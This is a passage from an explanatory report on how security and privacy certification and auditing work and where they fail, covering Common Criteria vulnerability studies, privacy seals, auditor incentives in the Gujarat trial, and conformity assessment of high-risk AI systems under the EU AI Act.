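Janovsky and colleagues wrote software to check Common Criteria certificates against the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws. They collected 5,356 certificates, 1,631 of them still active, and compared each product's name, maker and version with entries in the database. They found a match for 684 certificates (13%), and 362 of those had at least one known vulnerability.

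About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product got its certificate, and about 40% did so while the certificate was valid. Many of the flaws were probably in the product during the evaluation, but a laboratory can't find unpublished flaws by searching public sources, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the laboratories did poor work. They show that a certificate is a weak guarantee against flaws that researchers or attackers discover later.

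The other 41% of the flaws were already public when the certificate came out, so the laboratory could have known about them. Some of these products may have included a fix, which the public documents often don't mention. The software also counted flaws in parts of a product that lay outside the certificate's scope, so the 41% is an upper limit on what the laboratories overlooked. But laboratories did overlook some flaws. One vendor's update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified.

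The 13% match rate limits what these figures can show. A product is more likely to appear in the database if someone has found a flaw in it, so the 53% of matched products with a vulnerability (362 of 684) is probably too high for certified products in general. The share of all certificates, about 7%, is probably too low, because the software looked for close matches and the database is incomplete.

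The largest gap is smartcards, which Janovsky and colleagues left out of their main analysis because the smartcard industry doesn't usually report flaws to this database. They found only 23 affected smartcard certificates, all traced to two famous flaws. One was ROCA, a weakness in some Infineon chips that let attackers work out a user's private key. Smartcards and their chips make up many of the products certified at EAL4 and above, so the study provides the least evidence about the products that were evaluated most thoroughly.

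The certificates' documents were useful once someone had discovered a flaw. Certificates often refer to each other, for example when a bank card contains a certified chip. Starting from 16 certificates that their software linked directly to ROCA, Janovsky and colleagues found another 119 that referred to them. Such a search might have helped Estonia, whose identity cards used the flawed software. An official warning circulated among EU governments in June 2017, but it named other products, and Estonia didn't learn that its cards were affected until September. Even with these references, an expert would have had to notice that the Estonian chip used the same software library.

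### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

If deeper evaluation makes products safer, products at higher assurance levels should have fewer vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which measures whether products that rank higher on one variable tend to rank higher or lower on another. Ranks suit assurance levels because EAL4 is higher than EAL2 but isn't twice as secure in any measurable sense.

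Here is an invented example with five products:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Known vulnerabilities | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Place in order of vulnerabilities, fewest first | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6S ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of products and S is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of ranks. Here S is 16 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 38, so the correlation is 1 − 228 ÷ 120 = −0.9. A value of −1 would mean that every step up in level came with fewer vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no overall trend in either direction. Real data contain many ties, which need a slightly more general formula.

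For the real products, the correlation between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, practically zero. But this isn't good evidence that the level makes no difference, because a real effect would be hard to see in the data. The calculation used 2,927 certificates, only 684 of which had a match, so most products must have had a count of zero simply because the software couldn't find them in the database.

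The correlation with the average severity of a product's vulnerabilities was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have less serious flaws. Janovsky and colleagues call relationships of this size strong, which seems too generous, because the level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity ranks (−0.28 squared is 0.08). Severity could be measured only for products with a vulnerability, and the published significance level implies that there were roughly 200 of them.

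Some specific requirements correlated slightly more strongly with lower severity than the overall level did. The correlation with severity was −0.34 for the depth of the vulnerability assessment and −0.33 for how much of the product the vendor's tests covered. This is consistent with more searching removing the worst flaws, but a selection effect could produce the same pattern, since vendors may seek higher levels for simpler products or for products they already build more carefully.

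The study also has no comparison group of uncertified products. The most common types of flaw in certified products were similar to those in open-source software, but that does not show how many flaws either group has. It is therefore still unclear whether certification makes products safer.

### Where evaluations go wrong

The vulnerability data show results but not what happens in the laboratory. *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (Patel, 2026) identifies nine kinds of failure, drawing on published evaluation documents and Patel's experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory.

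| Stage | What can go wrong | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | The vendor leaves out features that customers rely on | The certificate doesn't cover them |
| Choosing a profile | The product lacks something that the profile requires | The vendor changes the product or gives up |
| Checking claims | The vendor lists twelve encryption options and the device offers nine | The vendor corrects the claim |
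| Collecting evidence | The documents describe a different build | Delay |
| Cryptography | The vendor can't explain a random-number chip that it bought from a supplier | Delay |
| Testing functions | Some behaviour is hard to trigger, so it gets less testing | The certificate looks the same |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | Evaluators search public sources and try fairly basic attacks | Skilled attackers find more |
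| Instructions | Administrators never see the separate guide to the certified set-up | They run a set-up that nobody tested |
| After certification | Updates and changed settings move the product away from the tested version | The certificate no longer applies |

In the encryption example, an auditor who only read the vendor's document would count twelve options, but an evaluator who connected to the device would find nine. Laboratories usually also catch missing features, poor evidence and cryptographic gaps before certification, so these problems take up the vendor's time and money but don't mislead the buyer.

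The failures in the other five rows can remain when the certificate is issued. Testing is uneven, for instance, because it is easy to attack a device that is waiting for connections and much harder to make it start its own. Evaluators may also need a special version of the product to check that it shuts down safely after a fault, in which case they aren't testing exactly what customers buy. The search for unknown vulnerabilities depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time. Patel cites a certified device for entering card PINs that researchers defeated with a small hole in the case and a paperclip.

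Patel's list helps explain how a tested product can still be insecure, but it can't show how often that happens. Patel doesn't estimate how common the failures are, and the first-hand experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

### Products that change after certification

When a vendor fixes a security flaw in a certified product, the customer must either install the fix and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. Fast patching is one of the best-supported safeguards, so a customer who insists on the certified version could be less secure because of the certificate.

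Common Criteria lets vendors extend a certificate to a product with minor changes without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these maintenance updates for products in which flaws had become public. In one, the vendor changed the instructions so that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off, which suggests that the flaw was still there. In several others, the vendor argued that a flaw was out of scope and gave its reasons only in a confidential report.

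Patel thinks vendors could reduce the problem by designing products so that most fixes don't touch the evaluated functions. Devices could also have a command that lets the administrator check whether the current set-up matches the certified one, and some vendors already provide a tool for this. The check would detect a change, but it wouldn't certify the new set-up.

Software that changes weekly or daily is a harder problem. By the time a laboratory finishes a six-month evaluation of a product with weekly releases, the vendor has released about 26 newer versions. Cloud customers can't keep a copy in the certified state, because the vendor runs a single system and changes it continually. Patel adds that machine-learning components change whenever developers retrain them, and that evaluators can't list and test everything such a component might do.

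Patel describes two possible solutions. A scheme could certify only a small core that rarely changes, but attackers could then concentrate on the uncertified parts. It could instead certify the process that produces each release and test a sample of the releases. That would keep up with the software, but most releases would be untested and customers would have to rely on the vendor's process, which is the kind of assurance ISO 27001 already offers.

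## The incentives of applicants, auditors and regulators

Certificates can be misleading even when a standard's requirements are sound, because the organisation being assessed usually decides whether to apply, chooses and pays the assessor, and receives any reward for passing.

### Who wants a privacy seal

A famous bank gains little from a seal certifying its website. An unknown site that makes money from visitors' email addresses gains much more, and if the checks are light, the seal costs both about the same. This can lead to adverse selection, where the least trustworthy organisations are the most eager to be certified.

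In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested for adverse selection at TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites. (He is not Lauren Edelman, who developed the idea of symbolic compliance.) TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's member list with SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically, entered a new email address in each site's forms and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, treated sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy, and ran the same comparison for a rival seal, BBBOnLine.

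| | TRUSTe | BBBOnLine |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the seal | 924 | 287 |
| Untrustworthy sites among them | 50 (5.4%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Share of sites without the seal that were untrustworthy | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less.

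Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what sites do rather than from dishonest applicants. A site that offers downloads or asks for email addresses has more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and more reason to buy a seal. When Edelman compared only sites of this kind, the gap shrank but remained statistically significant. The published estimates imply that TRUSTe's members were about 1.5 times as likely to be untrustworthy as similar sites, rather than more than twice as likely.

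Edelman attributes BBBOnLine's better result to stricter checks, since applicants also had to join a local branch of the Better Business Bureau. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A group of 287 sites would normally include about seven untrustworthy ones, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. In Edelman's table, BBBOnLine's members did worse than other sites among those with forms or downloads, although Edelman writes that the good result held. Neither estimate is statistically significant. The stricter seal also attracted few customers, and the Bureau later closed it to new applicants.

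TRUSTe earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for rejecting one. According to Edelman, it revoked only two certificates in its first ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to demand a change from a member.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. It added that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes condemned sites too readily. It said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named had left, one had appeared on the member list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software for a new certificate. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its seal for more than 13 months.

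TRUSTe is right that the study measured something the seal did not promise. A site could disclose that it shared email addresses, send each visitor hundreds of messages a week and still follow TRUSTe's rules. Visitors probably didn't read the seal that narrowly. Edelman's comparison shows which sites held the seal but not what the seal changed, so TRUSTe may also have improved its members' behaviour even though they remained worse than other sites.

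In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that, between 2006 and January 2013, TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it advertised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe (2014) said the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and affected only customers on multi-year contracts. Its chief executive said it had reviewed the vast majority of these customers every other year. The payment comes to less than $200 for each missed review, a weak deterrent for a company whose customers could pay thousands of dollars a year.

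### Certified apps for children

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires American apps and websites for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting most personal data. Under its Safe Harbor programme, the FTC approves private organisations, including TRUSTe, to certify that companies comply. Certified companies face more lenient enforcement.

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. They ran each app for ten minutes on a phone that recorded what data the app read and where it sent them, while a program tapped the screen at random. No parent gave consent, so data that required consent should have stayed on the phone. They also identified 237 apps with a Safe Harbor certificate, which was difficult because most certifiers did not publish lists of certified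 apps.

| Share of apps that sent out | Certified apps | All children's apps |
|---|---|---|
| Location or contact details | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Data to companies that ban the use of their code in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Identifiers or other personal data without standard encryption | 32.5% | 40.0% |

Reyes and colleagues conclude that certified apps are not appreciably better than the others and may be worse. The first claim is better supported than the second, because 10 of the 24 certified apps that sent out location or contact details came from TRUSTe, which had certified only 24 of the 237 certified apps. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate among certified apps falls to 6.6% (14 of 213), and chance could explain the remaining gap. Certified apps did somewhat better on encryption.

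All 5,855 apps were in the family section of Google's app store, which requires developers to promise to comply with COPPA. The study therefore compares outside certification with self-attestation, and finds little sign that paying for an outside check made a difference.

Some of the apparent violations may have been legal. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell when one of the law's exemptions applied. *Why Some Children's Apps Might Not Be as Safe as You Think* (Nazerian, 2018) reports that ClassDojo, a certified classroom app the researchers criticised, said it had shared location data only from the sections for parents and teachers. Emily Tabatabai, a privacy lawyer, told Nazerian that children's apps can sometimes lawfully use a service whose own policy excludes children.

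Tabatabai also said certifiers rely heavily on privacy policies and questionnaires, and may not have the technical ability to see what an app does. The head of iKeepSafe, which certified ClassDojo, agreed that her organisation uses self-reported data, but said it also does a technical security review and withdraws the seal from companies that don't fix problems.

TRUSTe scanned its customers' websites for tracking software, but New York's attorney general found that in many cases the scans left out most or all of the pages for children. TRUSTe also withheld relevant results from customers and accepted their word that the trackers it did find were legal, according to the state's press release, published in the Madison County Courier as *Failures Left Visitors To Popular Children’s Websites Vulnerable To Illegal Tracking Technology*. It had 32 customers in the programme, according to the law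 firm Hunton (2017). It paid $100,000 in April 2017 and agreed to scan properly. Its chief executive said the case concerned the period before March 2015 and that the company had already improved its processes.

Regulators also have reasons to go easy on certifiers. An agency with a small staff needs somebody to do the checking, and withdrawing approval means admitting that it approved the wrong organisation. In July 2017, three months after the New York settlement, the FTC (2017) approved a revised version of TRUSTe's children's programme, noting that it closely monitored the company's compliance with its earlier order. That decision is defensible, since a certifier under close supervision may be more careful than one that nobody has investigated. But the same reluctance to withdraw approval could help explain why South Korea has been so slow to revoke certificates after breaches.

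The FTC has since become tougher. In 2021 it removed a certifier from the programme for the first time. A rule it adopted in 2025 requires certifiers to publish their lists of members, so anyone who repeats the 2018 study will no longer have to search for the certified apps.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Critics of certification often argue that auditors go easy on clients who can replace them. Nobody appears to have tested this with a randomised trial in security. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a trial with factories, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

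Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. A firm can't keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can revoke its licence for filing false reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

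The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the existing system for two years, and the other half got a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
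- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, to check how honest ordinary audits were. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

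The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The strongest evidence is that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at factories that couldn't choose their auditor than at factories that could. The firms used the same staff and equipment under both systems, so the difference must have come from the systems themselves.

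Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. (Standard deviations put pollutants with different units on one scale.) Nearly all the improvement was in wastewater, and it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This pattern matches how the regulator punished violations, because an honest report put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a factory or had its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

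The pollution result is less solid than the honesty result. Several extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers have good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because these factories had a record of violations. They can't say which part of the package worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but random assignment might have achieved little without repeat measurements. Given more than two years, factories might also have found ways to influence the colleges. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

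Payment-card scans are the security assessments most like the Gujarat audits, because a second scanner can repeat the first one's work a week later. The experiment in which six scanning companies certified a shop full of planted flaws worked like a repeat scan, except that the flaws were known in advance. The card companies could routinely rescan a random sample of shops that had passed, and drop scanners that kept missing obvious flaws.

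The package would be harder to apply to ISO 27001 or SOC 2. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate, so a mismatch between their reports is weaker evidence of dishonesty than two different readings from the same chimney. Auditors also need time to learn a client's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this is a problem. Random assignment would at least stop a vendor from steering hundreds of customers to the same two audit firms, as Delve allegedly did.

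Making security audits more honest might also prevent less harm than it did with pollution audits. The Gujarat reports went to a regulator that could shut a factory down, whereas a SOC 2 report goes to customers, many of whom don't read it. But a factory manager usually knows that the plant is dirty, while a company may not know that a former employee still has a working key. Honest security audits could therefore help even where nobody punishes bad results, by telling companies what is wrong.

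### What a certificate buys

Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution when honest audits made punishment more likely. Several privacy and security laws instead lighten the punishment for organizations that have certificates or similar proof.

| Law | What the organisation must show | What it can gain |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's privacy law | Efforts to protect privacy, such as a valid ISMS-P certificate | Up to 50% off the fine at one stage of the calculation |
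| GDPR | An approved certificate | The regulator must consider it when setting a fine |
| Ohio, 2018 | A written security programme that follows a recognised framework, such as ISO 27001 | A defence against lawsuits that blame a breach on poor security |
| Connecticut, 2021 | A similar programme | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent |
| Texas, 2025 | Fewer than 250 staff and a programme suited to its size | No exemplary (punitive) damages |

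The rewards differ in how much they depend on documentation. In South Korea, the certificate itself can earn the discount. In Ohio, a company doesn't need a certificate but has to prove in court that it was following its programme. Utah's similar 2021 law denies the defence to a company that knew about the threat and failed to act in a reasonable time. Under the GDPR, certification is one of eleven factors a regulator weighs, and it can count for or against the company. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on fines allow a regulator to treat a failure to follow the certificate's terms as an aggravating circumstance if it is directly relevant to the violation.

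Supporters argue that these rewards persuade companies to adopt good practices they would otherwise put off. Ohio's law states that it is an incentive for voluntary improvement and does not set a minimum standard. The argument is strongest for small firms with no security plan, which may benefit from a checklist as the weaker hospitals in Kwon and Johnson's study did. Rewards also seem to raise uptake, since government contracts were the most common reason for getting Cyber Essentials.

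Opponents argue that the rewards shield companies from the cost of their own carelessness. In 2024 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a bill that would have protected companies that substantially complied with recognised standards, saying it would encourage them to do the minimum.

Reducing fines for certified companies most weakens the incentive to take precautions that the certificate doesn't cover. Suppose that managing signing keys properly costs a company $30,000 a year and cuts its yearly chance of a breach from 3% to 2%, and that a breach would bring a $4 million fine. The precaution saves $40,000 a year in expected fines, so it is worth the money. If a certificate halves the fine and the auditor doesn't check the keys, the precaution saves only $20,000, and a company that cares only about money will drop it. But if a breach would also cost $2 million in repairs and lost business,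 the precaution again saves $40,000 and the company will keep it. The discount therefore does the most harm where fines are a company's main loss from a breach, as when the victims are members of the public who can't easily take their business elsewhere.

Little evidence shows which effect is larger, and no published study appears to test whether the state laws reduced breaches. The states passed these laws in different years, so researchers could study them the same way as the breach-disclosure laws. The effect would be harder to detect, however, because an Ohio company may have customers nationwide who can sue it elsewhere under other states' laws.

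A certificate can protect a company that should not have passed. In September 2016, New York accused four companies of letting outsiders track children on their websites. Viacom, Mattel and Jumpstart paid $835,000 between them, but Hasbro, which belonged to TRUSTe's Safe Harbor programme, paid no fine, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*. (The state's press release is worded as if all four had paid.) New York later said TRUSTe had not adequately checked several sites, including Hasbro's. Hasbro may well have trusted the certificate in good faith. But if a careless check gives a company the same protection as a careful one, companies have little reason to pay more for the careful one. Generous legal rewards for certification can therefore worsen both adverse selection and lenient auditing.

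Regulators can limit this by checking what the certificate covered, as South Korea's did when it refused to reduce SK Telecom's fine. Halving the final fine would have saved the company 67 billion won (about $45 million), so Korean companies have a strong reason to widen the scope of their certificates if they expect the regulator to keep refusing reductions on this basis.

Lee Yeon-hee, the lawmaker who obtained South Korea's incident counts, has accused large companies of using certification mainly to reduce their fines. That may become more accurate in 2027, when ISMS-P is due to become compulsory for large holders of personal data. These companies will no longer need an incentive to get certified, so if the fine reduction still applies to them, its main effect will be to lower what they pay after a breach.

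## How conformity assessment works under AI regulation

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on sale. For most high-risk systems, the company that sells the system will do the assessment itself. Others need a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out such assessments. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, and the first of them now start in December 2027.

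### Which systems need an outside assessor

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it has a safety role in a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a listed use.

A hypothetical software company sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant. Example Shoes, the shop from the GDPR example, uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the provider.

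A provider can avoid the high-risk rules if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the list, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. The scoring tool doesn't qualify for this exemption because it profiles people. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The original Act required the entry to include a short summary of those reasons, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that also postponed the deadlines (European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)), removed that requirement. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but journalists and researchers will find it harder to spot dubious exemptions.

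Who assesses a high-risk system depends mainly on its use, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page and the Omnibus amendments:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and courts, unless the system is biometric | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
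| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |
| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Whoever the product's own law requires, outside the AI Act's procedures |

Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. No such standard yet covers the requirements for the systems themselves, so if the rules applied today, new biometric systems would generally need to be assessed by a notified body. For systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

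The Commission can extend third-party assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses. In deciding, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents or minimises harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It would therefore need the kind of evidence about outcomes that is missing for most security certificates.

### A hiring tool, from design to sale

The provider starts with risk management. Article 9, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds it sets in advance.

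For the scoring tool, the obvious risk is discrimination. The Act doesn't fix the measure of discrimination, and the choice can decide the result. The provider might get these figures from a test:

| Invented test result | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 320 | 260 |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 30 | 60 |
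| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 35% | 32% |
| Share of qualified applicants missed | 20% | 35% |

If the provider compared the shares of men and women shortlisted, it would see a gap of three percentage points and might accept it. It would find a larger disparity by comparing how often the tool rejects qualified applicants, because it rejects qualified women 1.75 times as often as qualified men. Either measure could satisfy the duty to set one in advance.

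The provider must also examine its training data for bias. The Omnibus lets the provider use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data are not enough. The provider may not pass the sensitive data on and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures on 13 subjects, including testing, data management, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. These rules concern the company more than the tool. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies follow parts of them in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked companies.

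The technical documentation describes how the tool works, where its training data came from, how a person can overrule it and how the provider tested it. It includes dated and signed test reports. The provider keeps this file for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request. Smaller firms may use a shorter form.

The provider then carries out the conformity assessment, which for a hiring tool is a procedure called internal control. Under the Act's Annex VI, reproduced on the page *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the tool match the documentation.

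Nobody has to retest the tool at this stage, so the only tests are the ones the provider designed and ran earlier. Internal control is a self-attestation, much like the scores that American defence contractors filed about their own security, and both carry penalties for getting it wrong. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, breaking most of the duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies the lower of the two applies, so a provider with €4 million in turnover would risk at most €120,000.

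After the assessment, the provider of a hiring tool signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance, and adds the CE marking also used on toys and electrical goods. The mark on a hiring tool means only that the provider has declared the tool compliant, although an employer such as Example Shoes might easily mistake it for an outside body's approval. If a notified body was involved in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

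Before the first sale, the provider also registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The public entry includes the tool's purpose, a brief description of its data and logic, and the instructions for use, but not the technical documentation. The instructions must state the tool's accuracy and, when appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. A provider might report the three-point gap in the instructions and leave out the 15-point gap.

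### After the sale

The provider must keep collecting data on how the tool performs. The Commission can no longer impose a template for the monitoring plan, but must publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can be reportable.

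But discrimination by a hiring tool is hard to notice. Example Shoes interviews only the people with high scores and never learns how good the others were. A qualified woman whom the tool rejected doesn't know how it scored anyone else. She can ask the shop to explain the decision and complain to the authorities, but she first has to suspect that something went wrong.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. The software company might retrain its tool on new CVs every month without a new assessment, but replacing the language model that reads the CVs would probably require one.

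### What a notified body adds

Software that judges callers' emotions from their voices is a biometric system, so a notified body may have to assess it. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure. The body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the documentation for each AI system. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's own tests don't satisfy the body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only when all other reasonable means have failed.

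If the system passes, the body issues a certificate. It then audits the quality management system periodically and may retest the AI system. The provider must report changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment.

A competent notified body with the hiring tool's test data could calculate the share of qualified women the tool missed, even if the provider had not. This is an advantage over internal control. But the body has to run its own tests only if it finds the provider's tests inadequate, so it could certify a system based on documents alone.

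The provider normally chooses the notified body. The Omnibus makes an exception for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and delegates the work to a notified body. The provider still pays the body directly but does not choose it, which removes one reason for the body to be lenient.

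Member states have been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for designating notified bodies, which the Omnibus lists as one reason for the postponement. To limit delays, it lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if they have shown that they meet certain independence and competence requirements. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

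### When the rules apply

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the Omnibus itself give these dates:

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
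| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before then exempts all later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to new customers for years without a conformity assessment. Tools intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

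Companies update most software often, so many tools will lose the exemption fairly quickly. But the exemption gives providers a reason to put off major redesigns, including ones that would make their tools fairer. Discrimination law still applies to an exempt tool, but nobody would have to document or assess it under the high-risk rules.

### The missing standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays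 to technical standards* later reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case they were late.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

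EN 18286 covers only a provider's quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". A provider that follows it can expect authorities to presume that its policies and procedures meet Article 17, but not that its hiring tool is accurate or fair. The provider can still assess the tool without further standards, but it has to work out for itself how much accuracy and fairness the Act requires.

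A standard could settle which measure of discrimination a provider has to use, so it matters who writes it. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

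### How ISO/IEC 42001 differs

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international management system standard for AI. It works much like ISO 27001, and an organisation can pay a certification body to audit it against the standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard, so a certificate gives no presumption that the holder complies with the AI Act. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, said in May 2024 that the standard did not completely match the law's final wording.

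Both standards concern how a company is run. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets its own objectives for AI, and its certificate may cover only part of what it does. The software company could get a certificate that covers its customer-service chatbot but not the hiring tool. EN 18286 instead follows the Act's list of what a provider of high-risk systems must have in place.

Following EN 18286 has legal effect under the EU AI Act, and providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can do so without an outside audit. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires an outside audit but has no legal effect under the Act. A buyer of a hiring tool who wants some assurance about the company could reasonably ask for both the certificate and compliance with EN 18286, but would still need test results for the tool.

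### General-purpose models

Many AI tools run on general-purpose models that other companies trained, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act regulates these models separately and does not require a conformity assessment, CE marking or notified body for them.

Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how they trained and tested the model. They must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Openly released models are mostly exempt from the first two requirements.

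The software company depends on this information because it is responsible for the hiring tool even if the fault lies in the underlying model. The Act requires the company to have a written agreement with the model's developer about the information, technical access and help it will get.

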